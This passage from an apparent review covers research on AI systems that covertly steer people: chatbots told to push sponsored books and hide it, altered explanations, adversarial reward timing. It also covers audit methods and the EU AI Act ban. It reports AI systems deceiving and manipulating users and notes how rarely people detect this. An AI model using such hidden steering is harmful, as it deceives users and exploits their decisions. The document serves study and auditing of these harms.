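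Most participants still described the manipulative agents as helpful. In the financial problems, 86.8 percent did so for the simpler manipulative agent and 78.9 percent for the one with tactics, compared with 97.5 percent for the neutral agent. In the emotional problems, the figures were 86.5, 75.6 and 87.2 percent, in the same order. People also gave all three agents similar ratings for how personal, sound and informative their advice was.

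This is only weak evidence that people noticed nothing. A customer who knows that a shop assistant is on commission may still find the assistant helpful and say so. It would be more informative to know whether the people who mentioned a hidden motive had resisted the steering, but there were so few of them that a comparison would have been very imprecise.

### Direct questions about bias

Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed any bias or promotional steering. Only 22.3 percent said yes when the chatbot had actively promoted the sponsored books, and 14.6 percent when it had been instructed to hide the promotion.

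People who said yes then had to name the products they thought the system had favoured. Of the books they named, 80.1 percent were sponsored; with the chatbot that hid its aim, the figure was 68.0 percent. Most people who missed the promotion therefore noticed no bias, rather than noticing it and naming the wrong books.

The published scores imply that roughly one person in ten also reported bias when the system had only moved sponsored books to the top. Only 24.4 percent of the books these people named on the search page were sponsored, and 37.6 percent of those they named in the chatbot's neutral list, while guessing would give about 20 percent. These people may have started with a general distrust of online shops, and so may some of the 22.3 percent who noticed active promotion.

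Psychologists have found a similar gap between sensing a regularity and knowing what it is. *Surprisingly inflexible* describes a visual search task in which a distracting item appeared in one place more often than in others. When asked, 47 percent of participants said the item had appeared in some locations more often, but they were no better at identifying the right location than those who said it hadn't, and the group as a whole did no better than chance. *Learning to suppress a location is configuration-dependent* found that the 16 people who reported a regularity in a similar experiment were more confident about where it was but no more accurate.

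The chatbot's methods help explain why so few people noticed the promotion. Its descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than those of other books, which it also described flatly or with caveats. People were more likely to pick a sponsored book when the chatbot did more of this, but because the chatbot chose its own tactics, this does not prove that the tactics caused the choices. A buyer sees only one conversation and cannot compare it with what a neutral chatbot would have written about the same books.

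### Altered explanations

Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to detect anything abnormal in the altered explanations that steered their decisions. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how useful, transparent, understandable and satisfying the explanations were, how well the explanations matched their own understanding, and how much they would trust the AI system. But Li and Yin did not ask them whether the explanations seemed odd.

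People mostly rated the altered explanations similarly to explanations from two standard methods, LIME and SHAP. The clearest exception was the toxicity task, where people trusted the AI system less with hostile altered explanations than with LIME. People were already good at judging toxicity, so they may have noticed more easily that an explanation made little sense. The difference may also be due to chance, since the researchers compared six ratings in four tasks.

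The ratings show that the altered explanations did not seem much worse than ordinary ones, which is enough for a designer who wants to steer people. But each participant saw only one kind of explanation, and someone who saw both side by side might have noticed a difference. The ordinary explanations were not always coherent either. In the income and reoffending tasks, LIME's numbers agreed with the AI system's answers only about as well as the altered numbers did.

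### Reward schedules

The reward-timing experiments provide almost no direct evidence about whether people noticed they were being steered. Dezfouli and colleagues reported no measure of awareness for any of their three tasks, in the article or in its supplement, *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. Their statement that the adversary used up the other square's rewards "without subjects noticing" refers only to rewards that people could not see because they had clicked the target. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues call their participants "unsuspecting" but also report no measure of awareness.

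Asking people about patterns would not be enough to fill this gap, because RaCaS works by giving people a pattern to notice. The people it steered most might be the most likely to say they had noticed something.

Researchers could instead ask whether the program seemed to favour one square and, if so, which one. But people might just name the square they had clicked most, which in a successful experiment is usually the target. A comparison group with randomly timed rewards would show how often people do this when nobody is trying to steer them.

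### Does it help to know that a source is unreliable?

People cannot always ignore information they know is unreliable. *Disinformation elicits learning biases* (Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, 2026) tested this with 204 people who chose repeatedly between pairs of simulated slot machines. In each pair, one machine paid out on 75 percent of trials and the other on 25 percent.

Participants never saw the true outcomes during play. One of three computerised sources reported whether they had won, and a star rating showed how reliable that source was. The first source was always accurate, the second was accurate 75 percent of the time, and the third 50 percent. The researchers explained this beforehand and quizzed everyone on it. Participants earned a bonus for true wins, so false reports could only mislead them.

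A source that is right half the time should have no influence at all. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 percent chance that they have just won. If the 75 percent source reports a win, Bayes' rule raises this to

(0.6 × 0.75) / (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25) = 82 percent

With the 50 percent source, both 0.75 and 0.25 become 0.5, and the answer stays at 60 percent. (A source that lied every time would be as useful as an honest one, because people could reverse its reports.)

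People learned much less from the less reliable sources, but they were still about five percentage points more likely to repeat a choice after the 50 percent source reported a win than after it reported a loss. In the researchers' model of learning, this source had about one-sixth as much influence as the honest one. Even this small influence made people's choices less accurate.

An earlier experiment by the same team, with 104 people, found no evidence of learning from a 50 percent source. Its participants dealt with one pair of machines at a time, while those in the main study had to keep track of three. Vidal-Perez and colleagues suggest that the extra mental load may have made it harder to filter out the useless reports. They also note that they had not told people that a source that lies half the time is no better than a coin toss. The smaller experiment may also have missed a weak effect.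 One reviewer, whose comments the journal *eLife* published with *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, accepts that the researchers left mental load for later work, but says this limits how far the results generalise.

Honest reports had more influence when they came right after a report from the 50 percent source about the same pair of machines. People also seemed to believe good news from the two unreliable sources and ignore bad news from them. This result is less certain because a habit of repeating choices can produce a similar pattern.

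Knowing that a source was unreliable therefore protected people quite well, but not completely. The conditions made this easy, because people knew exactly how often each source lied and the lies were random. An assistant that lies only when people trust it most would be harder to discount, especially for someone who has to learn from experience how reliable it is.

Such knowledge would help even less in the two-square task, where every result people see is true. Someone who heard that the program was unreliable might start to doubt those results.

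### What a warning changed

The warning and "Sponsored" labels that Salvi and colleagues tested raised people's average score for identifying promoted books from 17.9 to 35.1 percent, with people who reported no bias scored as zero. The share of choices that were sponsored fell by about six percentage points, but this change was not statistically significant.

The warning may still have had some effect. The standard errors are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 percentage points in the share of sponsored choices to a rise of about one. Even a 12-point fall would have left sponsored choices far above chance. The researchers tested the unwarned group in January 2026 and the warned group in February, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

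One explanation is that people could see from the label that a book was sponsored without realising that the chatbot was also playing down the alternatives. The chatbot used much the same tactics with or without the label, and sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Learning the full purpose of the experiment also put people off their books about as much whether or not they had been warned, so the warning had apparently left something out.

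Li and Yin suggest that teaching people about AI explanations beforehand might protect them, but they did not test this. A pause before each choice would probably help most in the go/no-go task, where people know the rule but press too quickly. In the two-square task, showing people the results for both squares would be more useful than a pause, because extra time would not reveal the rewards they had missed.

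Any test of a warning, a lesson or a pause should also include an honest adviser, to check whether people start rejecting good advice too. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, the neutral agent led to a better choice in 31.7 percent of the financial cases and 28.2 percent of the emotional ones. A warning that made people ignore every agent would protect them from the manipulative ones but also deprive them of this benefit.

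## Detecting steering from records and tests

People seldom notice that a program is steering them, so an investigator may have to detect it from records or by testing the system. The most informative record lists every reward the system assigned, including those nobody collected. Usually only the operator has this list, though a regulator may be able to demand it. Outside researchers are more likely to have records of people's choices and the outcomes they saw, or to be able to open accounts and watch how the system responds.

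### Counting the rewards people missed

With a full record, an investigator can check whether the timing of the rewards had anything to do with the person's choices. If it did not, someone who clicks a square on 70 percent of trials should find about 70 percent of its rewards:

expected finds = rewards assigned × clicks / trials

An earlier example described an invented participant who clicked the target 70 times and the other square 30 times.

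| | Clicks | Rewards assigned | Expected finds | Actual finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 70 | 25 | 17.5 | 22 |
| Other square | 30 | 25 | 7.5 | 3 |

This participant found 25 rewards in total, as many as expected, so you couldn't detect steering from their winnings. But they found 4.5 more than expected on the target square and 4.5 fewer on the other, an imbalance of nine.

A permutation test estimates how often chance would produce an imbalance this large. The investigator keeps the clicks in their real order, rearranges the rewards, and recounts the rewards found. This is repeated thousands of times, and the p-value is the share of rearrangements with an imbalance of nine or more. Shuffling each square's rewards freely among the 100 trials produces such an imbalance less than once in a thousand tries.

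However, free shuffling exaggerates the evidence because clicks come in runs and rewards may come in clusters. Two series that both change slowly often line up by accident. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) simulated brain cells whose activity drifted at random, independently of a learning task. A standard test still linked 42 percent of the cells to the value of one of the task's two options, when it should have linked slightly under 10 percent.

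One remedy is to rotate the list of rewards instead of shuffling it. The investigator moves every reward along by the same number of trials, and those that pass the end return to the start, so the clusters stay almost intact. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* uses this test on recordings from monkeys. A session of 100 trials has only 99 rotations, so even the most extreme imbalance gives a p-value of about 1 percent. For stronger evidence, investigators can pool many sessions and rotate each by its own random amount.

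Rotating the rewards works badly if behaviour changes over the session. RaCaS, the program that won the Choice Engineering Competition, leaves many of the other option's rewards until the end, and a rotation would move them to a time when people were choosing differently. Investigators could instead pair each person's clicks with the rewards assigned to somebody else, which keeps every reward on its original trial. If a program adapts to each person, that person's clicks should miss more of the rewards it hides than a stranger's clicks would. The swap cannot detect steering by a static schedule, because everyone has the same list of rewards. To test whether that list steers people, investigators would have to compare it with randomly timed lists on new participants.

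RaCaS would be hard to detect in one session but easy in many. By the earlier estimate, based on averages from Shani-Narkiss and colleagues, people found about 18.9 of the target's rewards and 6.5 of the other option's, instead of the 17.5 and 7.5 expected if reward timing were unrelated to their choices. The gap between the two options is therefore roughly 2.5 rewards larger than expected, which is within the ordinary variation for one person. Across all 262 participants, the average excess is more than ten times its standard error, at least by the simple shuffling test.

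People can also find more rewards than expected by following streaks well, as participants who faced other competition schedules probably did. Someone who does this on both squares will tend to find extra rewards on both. Finding more rewards than expected on one square and fewer on the other is more suspicious.

A more direct test is to predict each reward from the person's earlier clicks. If the timing is random, the predictions should do no better than chance. Under RaCaS, they would do better because the other option's rewards mostly appear after an unbroken run of target clicks.

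If the operator claims to use a random rule, investigators can generate thousands of artificial schedules from that rule and compare them with the real ones. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* uses such artificial schedules, which it calls pseudo-sessions, to check for accidental links between brain activity and the side on which a stimulus appeared.

All of these tests require data on what the person would have received for a different choice. Experiments record this, but most commercial systems probably do not. For example, a video service has a record of what a user watched, but not of how much they would have enjoyed a film they skipped.

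### Fitting a network to people's choices

Investigators who lack a list of missed rewards can fit a model to people's choices and the outcomes they saw, then check the model for anything unusual. George and colleagues propose such an audit in *Attractor Inversion*, fitting a four-unit recurrent network to behaviour and examining its fixed points. A fixed point is the choice tendency the network settles into when it repeatedly receives the same input, such as "clicked left, no reward".

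If the Q-learner from the earlier sections, with its inverse temperature of 3, keeps clicking left without a reward, its value for the left square falls towards zero, while its value for the right square stays the same. If the right square's value is 0.25, the chance of clicking left approaches a fixed point of 32 percent. Researchers usually express this chance, P, as log odds, ln[P/(1 − P)], which are zero for an even chance and −0.75 here.

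A neural network has no such formula, so researchers search for its fixed points numerically. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing attractor geometry in human decision making via low-dimensional RNNs*, hold the input constant and look for the internal state that changes least from one step to the next. They start the search many times from states the network reached while processing real data.

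In George and colleagues' two-option task, the fixed point for unrewarded choices of one option was −0.24 under ordinary conditions and +1.11 under an adversary. If these are the log odds of choosing that option, then after a long series of misses the network chose it 44 percent of the time under ordinary conditions and 75 percent of the time under the adversary. They found no significant change in the fixed points for rewarded choices. This pattern fits the tactics of the 2020 adversary, which kept people clicking the target through many unrewarded trials.

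In the go/no-go task, the fixed point for the no-go stimulus moved from −2.81 to +1.32. The fixed point for the go stimulus split into several unstable ones, so a small disturbance would push the network away from them.

The no-go result probably exaggerates the change in behaviour. If the scale is the log odds of pressing, the chance of a wrong press rose from 6 to 79 percent. But in the 2020 go/no-go experiment, people who faced the adversary averaged 11.7 errors of both kinds combined, so on average they pressed wrongly on at most about a third of the 35 no-go trials. A fixed point describes what would happen if no-go stimuli kept coming. Long runs of them are very rare when nine trials in ten are go trials, so the network is extrapolating from very little evidence.

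George and colleagues suggest fitting a network to each user's records, finding the fixed point for unrewarded choices, and flagging users whose fixed point drifts outside the normal range. They call this the first deployable auditing framework for such steering. Their two published abstracts give no data source, number of participants or error rates for the audit, so there is not yet enough evidence that it would work on real users.

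The audit would also need a lot of data from each person. Ji-An and colleagues reduced this requirement with knowledge distillation. They trained a large "teacher" network on everybody's choices, then trained a tiny "student" network for each individual to match the teacher's predictions for that individual. In one task with mice, this cut the number of trials needed to beat the best classical model from 3,000 to 350. It also worked for people who had completed 150 to 200 trials each.

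Distillation could mislead an audit because the student learns partly from other people's behaviour. If most of the teacher's data came from steered users, a student fitted to an unsteered user might look steered too. An auditor could test for this by training the teacher only on people known to be unsteered, but that teacher might recognise steering less well.

### Has the person changed, or only the network?

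A different sequence of rewards can move the fitted fixed point even if the person's learning rule and parameters stay the same. With randomly timed rewards, the right square gives a reward on about 25 percent of clicks, so the Q-learner values it at around 0.25 and the fixed point for unrewarded left clicks is −0.75, as above. If an adversary hides most of the right square's rewards, so that it gives one on only 5 percent of clicks, the same Q-learner values it at around 0.05 and the fixed point rises to −0.15.

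This simple learner cannot reach a fixed point above zero, so the example does not fully explain the rise to +1.11. A habit of repeating the last choice could explain the rest. People already have this habit, so the adversary would not need to create it, but long runs of target clicks would give the network more chances to pick it up.

The parameters of a model fitted to a person's choices also change from task to task. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, had the same 291 people, aged 8 to 30, do three learning tasks in one session. The average learning rate for good outcomes was 0.07 in one task, 0.22 in another and 0.77 in the third, where the better option switched without warning and learning quickly made sense. People's learning rates in one task did not predict their rates in another. An unusual fixed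 point could therefore mean that a user has moved to a different kind of task, or perhaps that their app's layout has changed.

George and colleagues could easily test for this by running identical simulated Q-learners under ordinary and adversarial schedules and fitting four-unit networks to both sets of choices. If the fixed points differed as much as they did for people, the audit would be measuring the schedule rather than a change in the person. The audit could still help detect unusual schedules, but the reward-counting tests do this more directly when the records are available.

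To find out whether people themselves have changed, researchers could follow the steered session with a short test in which everyone gets the same rewards at the same times. A control group that had faced random rewards would take the same test. Any difference between the fitted networks would then have to come from what people carried over from the earlier session.

### Can anyone predict who will be steered?

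George and colleagues also report that a person's baseline fixed point predicts their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60 and a slope of −0.86. About 36 percent of people were resistant, and they were close to indifferent at baseline. The researchers suggest that a platform or regulator could therefore identify people at risk before steering begins.

Chance alone usually produces a negative correlation between a baseline and the change from it. Someone who happens to score unusually low the first time will probably score higher the second time, even if nothing has happened in between. The calculation makes this worse because the change is the second score minus the first, so any random error that lowers the baseline also increases the change.

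Lega, Cattaneo and Costantini (2022) show in *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level…* that baseline scores can correlate with change even when the scores are random. They used 50 pairs of unrelated random numbers as scores before and after brain stimulation. The correlation between the "before" scores and the change was −0.67. With an unlimited number of pairs, it would be −0.71.

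If the two scores are related, the correlation expected from chance is weaker. When both have the same variance and correlate by r, it is

−√[(1 − r) / 2]

George and colleagues' figures allow a rough check, assuming that susceptibility means the change in the same fixed point. The slope of −0.86 implies that someone who starts one unit higher than another person ends up only 0.14 units higher on average. Combined with the correlation of −0.60, it implies that the two measurements correlate at only about 0.12 and that the variance is about a third larger under the adversary. With a correlation of 0.12, the formula gives −0.66. The reported −0.60 is slightly weaker, so it is not evidence that some people are more susceptible than others.

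As another check, Lega and colleagues recommend correlating the change with the average of the two scores instead of with the baseline. This removes the built-in negative correlation. Under the same assumption, the resulting correlation is about +0.14, which is weak and in the opposite direction. This check can also mislead if one set of scores contains more random error than the other, which is possible here because people faced different schedules.

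A correlation between baseline and change can still reflect something real. Studies have found that stroke patients with worse movement at first tend to improve more. In *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022) argue that this is not just a statistical artefact, partly because patients' scores became less spread out as they recovered. George and colleagues' numbers imply the reverse, since the fixed points became more spread out.

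It is also unclear how George and colleagues obtained a baseline for each person. Their two tasks match those in the 2020 experiments by Dezfouli and colleagues, whose data are public. In those experiments, the people who faced the adversary had no ordinary session beforehand, and the ordinary data came from other people. If George and colleagues used these data, they may have simulated how networks fitted to unsteered people would respond to an adversary. The correlation would then describe the susceptibility of networks, not people. They could also have taken the baseline from the first part of a steered session, but the steering would already have begun.

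A convincing test would measure each person's fixed point twice before any steering. Researchers would use the first measurement to predict the effect and the second to calculate the change, so that a random error in one measurement would not affect both the prediction and the change. They would then randomly assign people to the adversary or to random rewards. If the first measurement predicted the change only among people who faced the adversary, it would be measuring susceptibility.

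### Why most flagged users might be false alarms

Even a good test makes many mistakes when few people are being steered. Suppose a platform has 10,000 users and steers 1 percent of them. The test flags 90 percent of steered users and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others.

| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Steered | 100 | 90 |
| Not steered | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged users, or 15 percent, have been steered. A 5 percent false-alarm rate is not especially bad, since an auditor gets it by taking the middle 95 percent of unsteered users as the normal range. The rate would have to fall to about 0.9 percent for half of the flags to be correct.

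Testing flagged users again on new data would help if the errors were independent. The second round would leave 81 steered users and about 25 others, so about three-quarters of the remaining flags would be correct. But some people who weren't steered have unusual habits, and they would probably be flagged both times.

An auditor could instead ask whether the platform steers anyone at all. If it steered nobody, the test would flag about 500 users, and chance would be unlikely to explain the extra 85. But this conclusion depends on knowing the false-alarm rate very precisely. If the rate were 5.85 percent instead of 5, the test would flag about 585 users without any steering, and a rate measured in a laboratory could easily be wrong by that much on a real platform.

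The problem mostly disappears if a system steers all of its users. The auditor can then compare the users' average behaviour with that of a control group, without having to decide who was steered.

### Testing the system with simulated users

An investigator who can open accounts can test a system with scripted bots that simulate users, without relying on records of real people. If two bots' histories differ in only one detail and the system repeatedly treats them differently, that detail is probably the cause.

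*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) describes an experiment of this kind. In a learning phase, all of the bots watched the same sequence of videos, which gave YouTube's recommender the same history for each. The bots then behaved differently, so the researchers could separate the effect of the recommendations from that of users' own preferences. To measure how quickly a user's old tastes stop affecting recommendations, the researchers gave half of the bots a history of 30 videos and the other half 120 before switching them to other content. They based the bots on real people's viewing records because a recommender's effect may depend on the kind of person using it.

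Bots can also test whether a platform reacts to who someone is rather than what they do. Older and younger users differ in behavior as well as age, so an ordinary comparison of the two groups mixes both effects. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) separates profile from behavior by giving AI agents the same behavioral rule but different profile details. The agents' clicks may still diverge if the platform shows them different things. The measured effect then includes both the platform's first reaction to the profile and everything that follows from it.

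*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) sorts audits by what the auditor changes. An auditor can change the recommendation algorithm, which normally requires the operator's help, or the behaviour of other users. Changing other users' behaviour can show, for example, whether their ratings of a film affect how someone else rates it. This second kind of audit matters for likes and other rewards that come from other people but reach the user through the platform.

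An investigator testing a reward schedule could use bots to find the rewards that people never see. Suppose the program always responds the same way to the same history. One bot plays a full session of 100 trials. A second bot copies its choices until trial 40, then clicks the opposite square and sees the reward the first bot missed. With one extra bot for each trial, 101 accounts would reveal the complete schedule for that history. If the program makes random choices, the investigator needs many bots for each trial and can recover only the probabilities.

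Investigators could then repeat the test with a different history. If the rewards on the other square move to whichever trials the bot is least likely to check, the program is adapting to its user. If they stay where they were, the schedule is static, at least for the histories tested.

Bots can show how a system behaves but not how strongly it affects people. A bot that follows a fixed script cannot be steered, and one that imitates people may respond too strongly, as the 2020 learner model did, or too weakly.

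Measuring the effect on people requires a randomised control group that gets the same number of rewards at random times. With the variation seen in the competition, a difference of 20 percentage points in target share would be detectable with a few dozen people, but a difference of one point would need about 2,300 people in each group to be twice its standard error. Operators can easily run experiments of that size, but outside researchers would usually have to recruit volunteers.

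### Exploitation or helpful personalisation

Suppose a running app and a betting app have both learned to send praise when a user is about to stop running or betting. The running app's user asked for help to exercise more, while the betting app's user has been trying to quit. Both users now do the activity more often, and both apps respond closely to their user's behaviour. The permutation test and the fixed-point audit could give the same result for both apps.

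A behavioural record alone cannot show whether a system is exploiting someone. An investigator also needs to know the system's objective and the person's interests. For example, the selfish and fair adversaries in the 2020 trust game could look alike in the first few rounds.

The system's objective may be in its code or training records. The two-square adversary's scoring rule, for example, leaves little doubt about its purpose. Commercial objectives can be harder to interpret. A system trained to increase the time people spend on an app might do so by showing them things they value or by making the app harder to leave, and its training score would be the same either way.

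A person's interests are also hard to identify, especially if the system has changed what they want. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) addresses this by evaluating recommendations against several versions of the same user's preferences. The researchers compared two recommenders in a simulation. One was rewarded only for satisfying users' preferences at the time, which its own recommendations could change. The other was also penalized for shifting those preferences in ways that random recommendations would not have.

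| Preferences used to judge the recommendations | Score without the penalty | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those users started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those users would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender without a penalty looked better when judged by the preferences it had helped to create, but it did very badly by the other two standards. A company that measured only current satisfaction would therefore choose the wrong recommender.

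These scores come from simulated users whose preferences the researchers knew exactly. With real users, an auditor would have to estimate those preferences from behaviour. When the researchers did this in the simulation, the bottom-row score for the recommender without a penalty rose from −1.09 to 2.05. The recommender with the penalty still scored better, but using estimates hid much of the harm.

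*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) objects that random recommendations are the wrong standard, because some people want their tastes to change. Someone might hope to learn to enjoy classical music and be grateful to a service that gradually introduced it. The paper argues that the only way to tell welcome changes from manipulative ones is to learn about people's meta-preferences, or their preferences about what to prefer.

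The simplest way to learn about people's meta-preferences is to ask them, before they use a system, what they would like to do more or less often. Their answers would distinguish the running app from the betting app. But many people have no clear view about how their tastes should develop, and a system that can change someone's preferences might change their meta-preferences too. A statement from before they began using the system is therefore better evidence than one from afterwards.

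### What the EU's ban requires

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation by AI systems. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. To prove a case of manipulation, an authority has to show all of the following:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
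- These techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, people make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to do so.

The European Commission published guidelines on these conditions in February 2025. They are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over what the law means. The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and leaves people able to decide for themselves. Under the guidelines, the ban can also cover a system that learned manipulative techniques during training, even if nobody intended it to.

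Because the law refers to the aim *or* the effect, an authority need not discover a system's objective if it can prove what the system did to people. A randomised comparison would be the best evidence, since it shows how often people chose differently because of the system. The reward-counting tests could help establish the technique by showing that a program hid rewards in response to people's clicks. A drifting fixed point would be much weaker evidence, because it might reflect only an unusual sequence of rewards.

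A reward schedule may not count as a banned technique. People can see the rewards they collect, so the schedule is not subliminal in the ordinary sense. An authority could argue that it is manipulative because it deliberately gives people a false impression of the options. That argument would be stronger if the operator had told users that the rewards were random.

Harm would often be the hardest condition to prove. Participants in the two-square task lost a few cents at most, which is far from significant. A betting app that used similar timing might cost some users thousands of euros, but the authority would have to separate the losses caused by the timing from those they would have had anyway. According to the Act's preamble, harm can build up over time, so many small losses may count together.

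Article 5 also bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, if they materially distort behaviour and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. For this ban, the authority does not have to show that the system used a manipulative or deceptive technique, but the vulnerability must come from a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. The habits that the 2020 adversary exploited are common to most people, so they would not qualify by themselves. The ban might still cover a system that exploited them in children or people in severe debt.
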